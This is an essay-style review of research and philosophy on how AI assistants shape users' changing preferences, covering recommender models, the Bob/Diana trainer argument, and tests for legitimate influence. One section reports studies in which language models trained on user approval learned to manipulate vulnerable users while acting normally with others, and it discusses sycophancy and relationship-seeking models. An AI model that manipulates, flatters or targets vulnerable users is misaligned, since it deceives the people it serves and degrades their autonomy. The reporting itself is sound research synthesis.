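For a personal assistant, "doing nothing" could mean falling silent or never having existed. If Alice has relied on her assistant's encouragement for a year, its silence may affect her as much as anything it could say. If it had never existed, she might have asked a friend for help, or used a different AI system with its own effects on her. The self she would have become under the influence of friends, advertisers and rival products does not necessarily have more authority than the one she becomes with the assistant's help.

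Asking people what they want can also influence their answers. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its results as survival rates instead of the equivalent death rates. Other studies found that choosing an option led people to value it more, especially if their initial preference was weak. An assistant that regularly asks Alice what she wants may therefore change her preferences.

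Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to define in practice, but think it is still useful for analysing systems in theory. They also think designers should be especially careful about influence where no sensible baseline exists. An assistant with full knowledge could predict what would happen under each possible definition of "doing nothing", but it couldn't determine from those predictions which one to use as the baseline.

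### Evidence that AI systems change their users

The theory shows what would be optimal, but evidence is needed to establish whether training produces influence and whether people's preferences really change. Early evidence came from simulations. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and three co-authors simulated users whose preferences changed with what they saw. They argued that training recommenders over long horizons rewards making users easier to satisfy, and found that keeping preferences close to how they would shift naturally could avoid manipulative behaviour and still hold users' attention.

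Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned manipulative tactics. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to them, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with the rest. This is good evidence that training on approval can produce influence, but weaker evidence about people, because the researchers decided in advance how the simulated users would respond.

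Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter and agree with people, is a real example of what training for approval can produce. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when annotators compare finished answers, a model can do well by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. But someone may approve of a flattering answer without wanting anything new, so sycophancy by itself doesn't show that preferences have changed.

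*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises several later studies of how such conversations affect people. Cheng and co-authors found that sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act considerately in conflicts with others. In a 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and co-authors found that tailoring arguments to a person had only a small effect compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical instructions. Landes and co-authors found that people rarely adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly.

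It is hard to tell from persuasion results whether people's preferences changed. Someone who supports a tax because a chatbot convinced them it will reduce poverty may care about poverty exactly as much as before. Cheng and co-authors' result comes closer to a change in what people want, but a change in belief could also explain it, since a person who is told they were in the right has less reason to apologise.

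Akbulut and colleagues ran a trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, a second group's had a summary of each person's survey answers, and a third group's had no personal information. How useful and competent participants found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Seeking advice from AI could also affect how willing people said they were to seek advice from other people.

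All three groups used a chatbot, so comparing them measures the effect of personalisation, not the effect of having a chatbot at all. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, measuring influence would also require a group with no chatbot.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about what people want. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", showing more or less warmth, humour, simulated emotion and interest in the user. They randomly assigned one of five versions to 2,028 UK adults, who each talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

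After four weeks, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions expressed more desire for future AI companionship than people who had used the colder ones. The difference was 5.83 points on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for participants' initial answers. In the single-conversation group, the researchers found no clear difference a month later.

How much people wanted the AI diverged from how much they liked it. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They also felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Across all versions, about 23 percent of participants showed a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. The relationship-seeking versions brought no detectable benefit to participants' emotional or social health.

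This is some of the better evidence that an AI system can change what people want, although the effect was modest and the researchers measured stated intentions, not what people did later. People who used the relationship-seeking versions also saw the AI more as a friend and less as a tool (by 14.48 points), and were somewhat more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious (by 4.93 points). Some of the new desire for companionship may come from those beliefs. The study also doesn't show that training produced the influence, because the researchers themselves made the model relationship-seeking.

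Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on people's judgements of single interactions, which is when relationship-seeking AI appeals most. Judgements over a longer period would show that the appeal fades, much as they show the drawbacks of clickbait, but they might not change which version people prefer overall. Averaged over the month, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable, and about equally helpful. A developer who maximised a month of engagement ratings would therefore still choose a relationship-seeking version, and one who maximised people's desire to come back would have even more reason to do so.

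## Why the same preferences can call for opposite actions

People sometimes pay others to help change their own preferences. Someone who hires a personal trainer hopes to end up liking exercise, and accepts that the trainer will sometimes get them off the sofa when they would rather stay there. Carroll and colleagues use the example of an AI personal trainer to argue that knowing a person's preferences and how they change may not be enough to tell good influence from bad.

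### Diana and the AI trainer

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. If it nudges her, she is energised at the next step, and if it leaves her alone, she stays tired. When tired, she rates being left alone +10 and a nudge −100. When energised, she rates being left alone −100 and a nudge +100, and she applies these second ratings even to times when she is tired, though she knows she won't want a nudge then.

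These numbers are the same as Bob's. If we replace "tired" with "natural", "energised" with "influenced", and "nudge" with "expose to conspiracy theories", Diana's case becomes his. Yet many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but not let a system turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Suppose designers want a general rule for choosing policies, and the rule uses only the mathematical structure of each case. That structure is the dynamic-reward model without the labels that say what its situations, selves and actions stand for. The argument then runs as follows:

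1. Every possible history in Diana's case matches one in Bob's, with the same probability under matching policies and the same ratings from matching selves.
2. The rule therefore gives matching histories the same score.
3. It follows that the same policy comes out best in both cases.
4. If the system ought to leave Bob alone and ought to nudge Diana, the rule is wrong about at least one of them.

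Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has exactly one right way to behave, we may not be able to identify it from the structure alone.

The restriction to structure matters because an objective that mentioned exercise and conspiracy theories could treat Bob and Diana differently. Carroll and colleagues also describe a combined model in which chance decides which of the two cases the system faces, and they say any objective would go wrong in one of them. But if the model records which case it is, an objective can use that record to treat the two cases differently. Without the record, the system can't tell Bob from Diana.

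The researchers accept that designers can easily write a special objective for two simple examples. They think this will often be too hard for a system like a social media feed, where whatever it shows may influence someone's hobbies, travel plans or politics. Its designers would need a general rule for deciding which of those influences are acceptable.

### Are the two verdicts right?

The verdict on Diana is open to doubt, because she may have had a long day and good reason to rest. Carroll and colleagues raise this worry about paternalism themselves, and they let energised Diana decide only for the sake of argument. When they assess their eight objectives, they mark leaving Diana alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to judge. By that assessment, the several objectives that leave both Bob and Diana alone make no clear mistake.

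The argument still holds if nudging Diana is merely permissible, as long as exposing Bob is wrong. A rule based only on structure couldn't separate the permissible policies from the wrong ones, although a system that always did nothing would avoid the wrong ones. We can also keep the same numbers and replace Diana with a man with depression who dreads getting up, but is glad to be on a walk once his partner has coaxed him out.

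Tired Diana's ratings can be made to match natural Bob's even if she finds a nudge only mildly annoying while he strongly objects to conspiracy theories. Say she rates a nudge −5 and being left alone 0. If we multiply her ratings by 22 and add 10, they become −100 and +10, which are natural Bob's ratings. The new numbers express the same preferences, since only the zero and the unit have changed. Unless Bob and Diana share a scale, we can't tell from the ratings that she minds less.

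Even with a shared scale for comparing preferences, the strength of a person's objection is a poor guide to whether influencing him is acceptable. It could be wrong to draw someone into conspiracy theories even if he only slightly dislikes them, and it could be acceptable to encourage a man with depression to take a walk even if he hates the thought of it.

The argument depends on each case having a right answer, so whatever we decide about Diana, it can't support the no-answer reading of Carroll and colleagues' claim. It can support only the survival reading, on which the stated preferences and the facts about how they arise don't determine that answer.

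### What the description leaves out

An obvious reply is that the model leaves out what makes the two cases different. It records that Diana becomes energised after a nudge, but not that the nudge reminded her of a plan she had made. It also omits that Bob changed because he believed false claims.

Carroll and colleagues concede that their result depends partly on this incompleteness, but they reply that in practice it will be very hard to include everything relevant and to learn it from people, especially in the form of rewards. This practical difficulty is probably real, but their main claim is supposed to hold even with full knowledge, so we need to ask what would follow if the assistant also knew how each change came about.

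It could then tell the cases apart. But the fact that false claims changed Bob's mind does not by itself show that influenced Bob's ratings shouldn't count. To reach that conclusion, a designer also needs a premise, such as that preferences have no authority if a person acquired them by believing false claims. Two designers could agree about every event in Bob's life and still disagree about this premise. One might think people's present wishes deserve respect however they acquired them. We respect people's religious practices, for example, without first checking how they came to believe.

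Facts about how preferences arise are therefore separate from facts about what the preferences are, and they become relevant only when someone adds a normative premise about which changes to respect. Bob may have his own view about which kinds of influence are acceptable, and the assistant could learn it as one more preference, but natural Bob and influenced Bob may disagree about that too.

Fixed preferences can raise a similar problem. Someone who wants help baking a cake and someone who wants help forging a will could have exactly the same ratings, and a rule based only on the structure of the ratings would require helping both. But in those cases the ratings at least show what each person wants, and the main objection to helping the forger is that it harms others. The ratings of Bob's and Diana's selves aren't even enough to determine what would serve Bob or Diana.

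### Approval afterwards

Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several tests for telling legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed one for nudges, which influence people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any. A cafeteria might list its healthiest dishes first, for example. A nudge passes their test if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. On Pettigrew's (2022) reconstruction in *Nudging for changing selves*, this means that the person after the nudge would be glad of it if they had plenty of time, all the relevant evidence and no irrational ways of thinking.

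*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) distinguishes three groups of cases. In the first, people already have clear preferences, and the nudge helps them get what they want. In the second, they have a problem with self-control. In the third, they would be content with the result of more than one nudge, or their later preferences depend on the nudge, so asking whether they are better off by their own judgment may not favour one option. Diana may have a self-control problem, or the nudge may simply make her like nudges. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) describes the same problem in life-changing decisions, where people might be happy whichever option they choose. Paul and Sunstein think welfare might settle such cases, though it is unclear whether the different goods can be compared.

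The test seems to separate Bob from Diana. Given all the evidence, the influenced Bob would presumably stop believing the theories and wish the system had left him alone, while Diana might still be glad of her workout. But the test works for Bob only because his new preferences rest on false beliefs. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew imagines being firmly against adopting a child until his government wears him down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He adopts, and comes to love the child so much that when he learns of the government's methods, he is happy it used them. More evidence wouldn't change his mind, so the government's campaign passes the test.

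Deciding what counts as irrational also takes a normative judgement. Suppose a nudge gets a worker to raise her monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. Without it, she would keep the extra £60, because she gives her retired self very little weight. We should correct that weighting before asking her opinion if it is irrational, but not if it is just one reasonable way to value the future. Theorists of rationality disagree about such cases, so two people could apply the same test to the same worker and get different answers.

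### Approval before and after

Requiring approval beforehand as well would rule out the government's campaign. It would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana if we asked her on the couch, but perhaps not if we asked her on the day she installed it. The test therefore needs a rule about which earlier self to ask.

Theories of autonomy face a similar problem. Many count people as autonomous if they endorse their own preferences on reflection, and Pettigrew asks when they must endorse them. If the endorsement must come while they have the preferences, an addict may count as autonomous, but if it must come earlier, many new parents won't.

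Approval before and after can also let through a change for the worse. Pettigrew gives this example of someone deciding whether to adopt:

| When he rates the two lives | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

A man prefers being a parent to being childless, both before and after adopting, so a nudge towards adoption fits his preferences at both times. But adopting would take him from a life he rates 120 to one he rates 12. If the two ratings are on the same scale, he seems better off without a child, even though he would slightly regret not having one.

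Pettigrew's solution is to have the person judge the nudge, both before and after adopting, by a weighted average of their different selves' ratings. Suppose the man always gives his current self three quarters of the weight. Before adopting, the average for parenthood is 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99. Afterwards it is 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 128 = 41. The nudge fails because both averages are below the 120 for life without a child, which stays the same because his values wouldn't change in that life.

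In another of Pettigrew's examples, a man rates life without a child 12 and parenthood 8, but would rate parenthood 128 after adopting. With the same weights, parenthood averages 38 before adoption and 98 afterwards, so a nudge towards it passes Pettigrew's test. Pettigrew had earlier used this nudge to show that requiring only approval afterwards is too permissive, yet his own test rules it out only if the man gives his present self more than about 97 percent of the weight. Someone who cares about his future self might accept that, but someone who thinks the government has no business changing his values probably won't.

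Because Bob's and Diana's ratings are the same, Pettigrew's test can treat them differently only if their weights differ. The weights might well differ, since Diana may identify with her energised self while natural Bob finds a conspiracy theorist's values repugnant. If Bob and Diana have settled on weights, an assistant could learn them and would then know more about what they want. But Pettigrew notes that people often haven't set any weights. In that case, he would permit a nudge only on strong evidence that they would set weights that favoured it.

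He is cautious because he thinks governments, and perhaps others with great power over people's lives, should not shape what people want. The same encouragement to have a child might be acceptable from a friend. The dynamic-reward model doesn't specify who controls the system or how much power they have over the person.

### The person's own reasoning

Perhaps we should look at how people arrive at their new preferences instead of asking whether they approve of them. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes aspiration as working to acquire a value that one can't yet fully appreciate. Daniel, for example, gets so bored at a jazz concert that he falls asleep, but he suspects he is missing something. He listens closely for several weeks and comes to love jazz. Callard calls reasons like his proleptic, meaning that they rest on a partial, anticipatory grasp of a value he will fully understand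 only later.

This partly answers Ullmann-Margalit, who saw no standpoint outside a person's old and new values from which a transforming decision could be rational. Daniel's old tastes give him little reason to listen to jazz, and he doesn't have his new ones yet, but he still has some basis for his choice. Diana might be like him if she installed the trainer because she suspected that people who love running had found something worthwhile.

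But Bob could aspire to be a conspiracy theorist. He might suspect that official accounts leave something out, spend weeks reading forums, and gradually learn to see the patterns other members see. If we respect Daniel's change of mind and not Bob's, it may be because we think jazz is worth appreciating and the patterns aren't real, which is a judgement about what they found rather than how they looked for it.

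Many changes in preference that deserve respect involve no aspiration. People fall in love without meaning to, or lose a close friend and stop caring so much about their careers.

### Honesty and the ability to stop

Under a simpler test, an influence is acceptable as long as nobody deceived or pressured the person. The government's campaign for adoption fails this test, but a news feed could pass it and still influence people badly. Suppose the feed shows a man accurate reports of burglaries every night until he no longer wants to know his neighbours, though he can stop reading whenever he likes. We could call the selection of reports deceptive, but every feed selects what to show, so we would need to know which selections are fair.

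The test can also be too strict. Parents bribe and nag their children to practise the piano, and some of those children grow up grateful. Even the cafeteria's menu influences diners in a way they may not notice. Pettigrew cites experiments in which people tended to prefer whichever option they came across first.

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy by how far the person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it, not by whether the new values are good. In her examples, three people come to love jazz. She considers Daniel's change legitimate because he could have given up on jazz at any point. Elsa learned to love jazz in a cult that used drugs and coercive persuasion, which makes her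 change illegitimate. Finley came to love it after a recommender system kept showing them jazz videos, and Ammann thinks this case is unclear.

All three might now have the same reward function, so her account uses information that their preferences don't contain. It also suits Diana, as long as she can easily switch off the trainer. But being able to stop does little to protect people who no longer want to, such as influenced Bob, who may be free to close the app at any time.

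Some people also deliberately give up the ability to stop. A person entering treatment for addiction may ask the staff not to let them leave for a month, much as Alice asked her assistant to refuse her future requests. Saying that these people direct the process by setting it up gives the earlier self authority over the later one. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point and wants to test it against cases such as parenting and education.

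Some test might still work despite the counterexamples. Designers could require both honesty and an easy way to stop, which would exclude Elsa's cult and the government's campaign. But the system might still promote bad changes that people freely go along with, and prevent some good ones that begin with a little pressure.

### Preferences that adapt to what is possible

Questions about authority also arise when nobody is trying to influence anyone. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) defines adaptive preferences as preferences that people form in response to their circumstances and opportunities, typically by scaling back their desires to match what is possible. The philosopher Jon Elster argued in influential work that such preferences are not autonomous, but few writers would disregard them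 entirely.

Suppose a runner loses the use of her legs and, over a few years, comes to love chess more than she ever loved running. Suppose also that a girl wants to go to school, but her village doesn't let girls study, and she gradually comes to prefer housework. Both lowered their opinion of something they couldn't have, both are now content, and they could give their options the same ratings. Many people would gladly help the runner find a chess club but would hesitate to conclude that the girl doesn't need a school. Both women's preferences adapted to their circumstances, so adaptation alone can't be what is wrong with the girl's.

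*In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many adaptive preferences that other philosophers dismiss as irrational are fully rational and worth pursuing. Bruckner uses the person's own appraisal of a preference to decide whether it is worth pursuing. This test fits the runner, who can look back on how her interests changed and be glad. It also keeps outsiders from dismissing her contentment as second best.

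But the girl may judge her preference just as favourably, since the village that kept her out of school probably also taught her what girls should want. A defender of Bruckner could accept her preference as rational and still say that the village treats her unjustly. That seems right, but it leaves open whether an assistant should serve her by helping with the housework or by mentioning a school in the next town that takes girls.

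We might ask instead whether the person could still have what they gave up. The runner can't get her legs back, but the village could let girls into its school. This test would also count against the assistant that soothed Alice's worries, since she could still have become healthier. But the girl can't change the village's rules by herself, so giving up on school may be as sensible for her as turning to chess was for the runner. We therefore have to decide whose power to change things matters.

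### Noise or a change of mind?

The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues shows how hard it can be to interpret even a small preference change. People changed their answers to repeated pairs of patients about 6 to 20 percent of the time. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, years of life to be gained and past violent crimes. The results come from the 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks.

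The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. People who answered the repeated pairs consistently tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their choices fit two explanations. They may have been tired and saving effort, in which case an AI system that helps allocate kidneys should probably follow their earlier, fuller judgements. Or practice may have helped them work out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones.

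Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't reveal enough about why an individual changed, and that researchers need to learn people's reasons. But people can also describe their reasons inaccurately. Among participants who finished all five sessions and described how they had decided, those whose choices depended on only a few features tended to report that more features mattered.

The study's measure of stability, the share of times a person gave their most common answer to a repeated pair, has a similar limitation. Each repeated pair came up six times, twice in each of three sessions. Someone who chose patient A four times and then patient B twice scores 4/6, and so does someone who chose B twice at random moments. The first pattern looks more like a change of mind and the second more like noise. Comparing answers within and between sessions could help separate them. Giving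 both answers within a session of about 22 minutes suggests wavering, while giving one answer twice on Monday and the other twice on Friday suggests a more lasting change.

People changed their answers more often when the pairs were harder and when their decisions drew on more features. Both patterns suggest that the changes weren't just careless clicking. But someone who finds two patients almost equally deserving may change their answer without changing their values.

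People with less stable preferences were also harder to predict. The researchers compared the 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both less stable with the 147 whose answers and fitted models were both more stable. Neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. For a language model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points.

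Random answers raise a model's error rate even when people's moral views stay the same, so a higher error rate isn't evidence of moral change. Error that grows over time is better evidence, because a constant amount of noise wouldn't make it grow. In the less stable group, the error rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. That could reflect changing views, but boredom could also have made people's later answers more random.

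Three sessions spanned about 92 hours on average, from the start of the first to the end of the last, and five spanned about 201 hours, or just over eight days. That is long enough to show that someone's answers in one session may not predict their answers a week later, which is a problem for developers who collect preferences only once. But it leaves little time for the experiences that often change people's moral views. Two thirds of the eligible participants didn't complete three sessions, and their answers may have been more or less stable than those of the participants who did.

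A study lasting several years could show whether new answers persist. Suppose a man favours younger patients for a year, then cares for his elderly father and never favours them again. The change probably wouldn't be noise, but the researchers would still have to decide whether caring for his father had taught him something about fairness or biased him towards older patients.

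## Whether true, ideal or higher-order preferences would settle the matter

If caring for his father did teach the man something about fairness, then his old and new preferences were never equally good, and designers who couldn't choose between them were missing a fact. Perhaps every hard case is like this, and anyone who knew some further fact about Bob or Alice, beyond what each of their selves wants, would know which self to serve. Philosophers and economists have proposed several candidates for this fact.

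### Tastes that never change

In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that people's tastes are stable. They tried to explain even addiction and the effects of advertising without supposing that anyone's tastes change. Grüne-Yanoff and Hansson, cited by Carroll and colleagues, observe that this could be a claim about people or about which explanations are best. If it is only advice on method, it doesn't help Alice's assistant, since a theory can predict well by treating tastes as fixed even when they aren't.

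People's deeper preferences do sometimes stay the same while their more specific ones change. Pettigrew imagines that on Monday a friend offers to bring him ice cream on Friday. Early in the week he prefers lemon sorbet, but by Friday he always prefers dark chocolate. He should obviously ask for the chocolate, because all week he wants to enjoy what he eats, and only the flavour he enjoys changes. His brother once refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. This is funny because he was judging a future meal by his present tastes.

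A theory in which Alice's tastes stay the same might also explain her change of mind. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz studied people who make plans and then abandon them. People can do this even if their tastes never change, depending on how they discount the future. Suppose a burger is worth 10 to Alice when she eats it, and refusing it brings a health benefit a day later that is worth 16 when it arrives. She divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t. Thirty days ahead, the burger is worth 10/31, or about 0.32, and the benefit is worth 16/32, or 0.5, so she asks the assistant to refuse the burger. On the evening, the burger is worth 10 and the benefit 8, so she orders it. If she took off the same percentage for every day of delay, she would never reverse her choice.

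On this account, Alice's tastes never changed, but she still ranks the same two outcomes differently on the two dates, and the assistant still has to choose which ranking to follow. Strotz described two ways people cope with such reversals. They can bind themselves in advance, which favours the earlier self, or make only plans they will later be willing to carry out, which gives the later self a veto. A perfectly informed assistant could help Alice with either, but it would need a reason to prefer one.

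It is harder to say what stays constant for Aneri, who would come to value conformity more if she joined the police. Pettigrew thinks the most natural answer is that she always values getting whatever she endorses at the time. We could then score each moment of her life by how well it fits the values she has at that moment. This is the real-time reward objective, under which Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist. Under the same objective, Aneri should join the police, however much her values would have to change and however small the gain.

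Pettigrew adds the case of Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While writing it, she will badly want to have written one but won't much care for the writing itself. Once she has finished, she will stop caring about having written it. She would never get what she wants at the time she wants it, so the moment-by-moment score gives her no reason to start. Yet nobody would call her irrational for working towards something she values. We could avoid this result by letting each self rate the whole life instead of its own moment, but Pettigrew points out that this is a version of his own averaging proposal. The supposedly unchanging taste can therefore be defined in at least two ways, which lead to different advice.

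The theory explains away some apparent conflicts, including the ice cream case and probably many cravings. In other cases the survival reading still holds, because someone who knew all of Aneri's stated preferences would still have to choose how to combine them. The literal reading does worse, because if tastes never change, the difficulty can't come from preference change, yet Aneri's decision is as hard as before.

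### Preferences about preferences

Pettigrew uses the case of Giang to introduce higher-order preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. Giang values seriousness in everything and doesn't value frivolity at all. He could join in when his friends joke around, but he thinks it would be a waste of time. He also wishes he valued seriousness a little less, as his friend Gail does, and expects that spending more time with her would change him. The economist David George built a theory of welfare on higher-order preferences in 2001.

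Alice may also have a higher-order preference. If she wishes she didn't want the burger even while ordering it, her two instructions conflict but her higher-order preference has stayed the same throughout. An assistant that knew this would have a reason to refuse the order. It could find out by asking her a further question, without knowing anything about an ideal Alice.

One way to turn the idea into a rule is to weight each set of preferences by how much the person wants to have it. Take a man deciding whether to adopt, with invented ratings on a common scale:

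| Whose ratings | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| His present self | 6 | 4 |
| The self he would be as a parent | 3 | 8 |

Suppose he would much rather be someone who wants a child, and so gives the parent's ratings a weight of 0.8 and his own 0.2. Parenthood then scores 7.2 and life without a child 3.6, so he should adopt. But suppose that once he is a parent, he wishes he were someone who wants no children, and the weights swap. Parenthood now scores 4.8 and life without a child 5.4. His higher-order preferences changed along with his ordinary ones, and the rule doesn't specify which set of weights to use.

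Perhaps more often, people come to approve of whatever they now want. Natural Bob is glad that he doesn't care for conspiracy theories, and influenced Bob is glad that he does. We could ask which higher-order preferences each Bob would prefer to have, but those may change as well, and so on without end. According to Carroll and colleagues, George replies that most preference changes are first-order, and that we can still assess welfare when higher-order preferences change, as long as they don't change together with the others. That may be true of smokers and dieters, but it seems less likely for religious converts, new parents or influenced Bob, who are the cases in dispute.

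Stable higher-order preferences do not automatically deserve priority either. Pettigrew compares someone whose higher-order and lower-order preferences conflict to someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C. That person has to give up one of these views, but it could be either. In the same way, Giang could learn to enjoy frivolity or stop wishing that he enjoyed it. A gay teenager raised to feel ashamed may wish that he were attracted to girls, and few people today would want an assistant to side with that wish. Reflection can expose an inconsistency, such as circular preferences. But when someone's preferences are already consistent, it is hard to say by whose standards reflection would improve them.

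Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such preferences only indirectly. They suggest letting each reward function assign a value to the transition from one self to another. Natural Bob's reward function could then assign a low value to his conversion, and influenced Bob's could assign it a high one.

Appealing to higher-order preferences is the most direct challenge to the survival reading, because it relies only on what people can say they want. It succeeds where a person's selves share a higher-order preference and agree that it should decide, but otherwise the survival reading holds. It has no bearing on the no-answer reading, since something else could still decide a case that higher-order preferences don't. It gives the literal reading some support, because the preferences meant to settle the conflict may also change.

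### What a better-informed self would want

Perhaps the assistant should serve the preferences that Alice would have under better conditions. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed judging things from the standpoint of an ideal observer who knows and perceives everything. In 1959 Richard Brandt proposed an observer who is fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm, but "otherwise normal". Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, proposed in 2004 as a goal for advanced AI, is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky meant it for humanity as a whole, but Carroll and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to one person.

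They treat these proposals as versions of the privileged-reward objective, and say that nothing is wrong with it if designers choose a self whose ratings lead to good behaviour. But they warn that it can still change people for the worse, as when the system serves Derek's dream of being a poet and makes him miserable. This is less worrying if the chosen self is ideally informed. An ideal Derek would know what living as a poet is like, and if he still wanted that life for the actual Derek, it would be harder to call the result a mistake.

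Ideal preferences work well for influenced Bob, who would stop believing the theories if he had all the evidence. But nobody can question an ideal Bob. Designers would have to infer his preferences from what the actual Bob says and does, which requires knowing which of the actual Bob's choices were mistakes. Carroll and colleagues mention that if a method assumes people choose well, a weak chess player may appear to be trying to lose.

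More data would not remove this problem. *What is ambitious value learning?* discusses using human behaviour to learn a utility function that captures what people care about. It assumes the learner has unlimited computing power and data, and can even see what a person would do in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life. In the discussion below the essay, its author argues that even then the learner needs a model of the mistakes people make. For example, if Alice says she wants to be free of manipulation, she might be right, or she might be better off letting an AI system argue with her about her values.

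An assistant with full knowledge in Carroll and colleagues' sense knows how Alice's preferences would respond to anything it might show her, so it could predict which preferences she would end up with after each course of reflection it could bring about. But there are many such courses, and they may leave her with different preferences. In the same discussion, one participant suggests that someone who hears convincing argument A but not B may arrive at different life goals from someone who hears B but not A.

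Hearing both sides may not settle what Alice prefers, because her conclusion may depend on which she hears first. If she talks to a doctor first, she might conclude that a long life matters most and treat a chef's later case for pleasure as a temptation to resist. If she talks to the chef first, she might conclude that careful eating wastes a life, and accept a shorter one when the doctor later gives her the figures. She ends up with the same information either way.

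A defender can reply that such cases are rare. Another participant in the discussion hopes that the order of arguments will seldom lead him to conclude that something he now considers very important doesn't matter at all. If nearly every route led Alice to the same view, we would have strong reason to think that view is what she really wants. Whether the routes converge is an open empirical question, and the answer probably varies from person to person. It also depends on which routes we include. A month in Elsa's cult changes what someone wants, but few people would call it reflection, and to exclude it we need a view about which changes are legitimate.

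One proposal is to let the person decide how to reflect. In the first stage, an AI system would learn how someone wants their life to go while they work out their values. They might ask for a safe place to think, people to talk to, and protection from anyone trying to steer them. In the second stage, the system would learn their values only from lives that met those conditions. This is more attractive than having the designers choose, but it relies on the person being right about how to reflect. It also has to start from one of the person's selves. Natural Bob might ask for a good library, while influenced Bob might ask for the forums where he learned about the plot.

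The no-answer reading is false if the routes converge and ideal preferences are the ones that matter, because there is then a right answer. It remains possible if the routes diverge. The survival reading stands in both cases, because no list of what Alice's selves want includes the premise that her ideal preferences outrank those wants. Divergence would also give the literal reading some support, because the routes would diverge only because arguments and experiences can change what Alice wants.

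### One true scale of value

The man who cared for his father may have been learning about value itself. On the view that Pettigrew calls the One True Utility Solution, there is a fact about how good each outcome is, and people's preferences reflect their beliefs about that fact. If OU is a possible scale of objective value, then a person's own utility for doing a in circumstances s is

U(a, s) = Σ P(OU) · OU(a, s)

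where the sum covers every scale the person thinks might be the true one, and P(OU) is how likely they think it is. A change in preferences is then a change of opinion, such as a new parent might describe by saying that holding the baby taught them how much family matters.

Pettigrew's example is Effie, who is 20 and deciding whether to join the army. She considers two scales of value equally likely to be correct. Soldiering is worth 9 on one and 1 on the other, and civilian life is worth 5 on both, so she rates both careers at 5. She expects that by 30 she will be 90 percent confident in one of the scales, but she has no idea which. She will then rate soldiering at either 8.2 or 1.8, which average 5. (The manuscript gives different figures for the later Effies' ratings of civilian life, but on its own assumptions those ratings would still be 5.) Effie has no conflict to resolve, because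 her present estimate already reflects everything she expects to think later.

This works when later opinions are better informed, but sometimes they aren't. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes they will feel sure they are floating in outer space, but they shouldn't believe it now. If Fernando's generosity will fade for no good reason, he can disregard his later opinion too. His partner Franklin is harder to advise. Franklin now prefers to give part of his pension to health charities and expects to prefer educational ones when he retires, but he considers both views reasonable and has no more evidence at one age than at the other.

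Pettigrew thinks someone like Franklin should treat his other selves as sources of evidence, and he borrows a case from Titelbaum and Kopec to show how. Ten people with the same evidence judge a series of claims. Each time, nine are right and one is wrong, but nobody can predict which one, so you are 90 percent confident in your own judgement. If you then ask one other person at random and they disagree, your confidence should fall to 50 percent, since the two of you are equally likely to be the one who is wrong.

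To apply this to Bob, suppose an assistant starts with no view about whether exposure is good for him, and natural Bob is right about such things 90 percent of the time. If influenced Bob is equally reliable and they make their errors independently, their disagreement leaves the assistant at 50 percent. If influenced Bob does no better than a coin toss, the assistant should be 90 percent confident that natural Bob is right. The assistant's confidence therefore depends on how reliable each Bob is. People in Titelbaum and Kopec's room find out afterwards which claims were true, which gives them a track record. Nobody can check afterwards how good Bob's life was in the same way, so the assistant would need its own view of a good life before it could tell which Bob was the better judge.

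Pettigrew rejects the theory for a different reason. He accepts that some things are objectively better than others, since almost everyone agrees that the destruction of the world would be worse than a scratched finger. But the theory also requires facts about whether self-direction is better than conformity or physics is better than playing in a band, and by exactly how much, which he finds extremely implausible. A believer in objective value could claim that there are fewer such facts, but that would leave some of these choices open.

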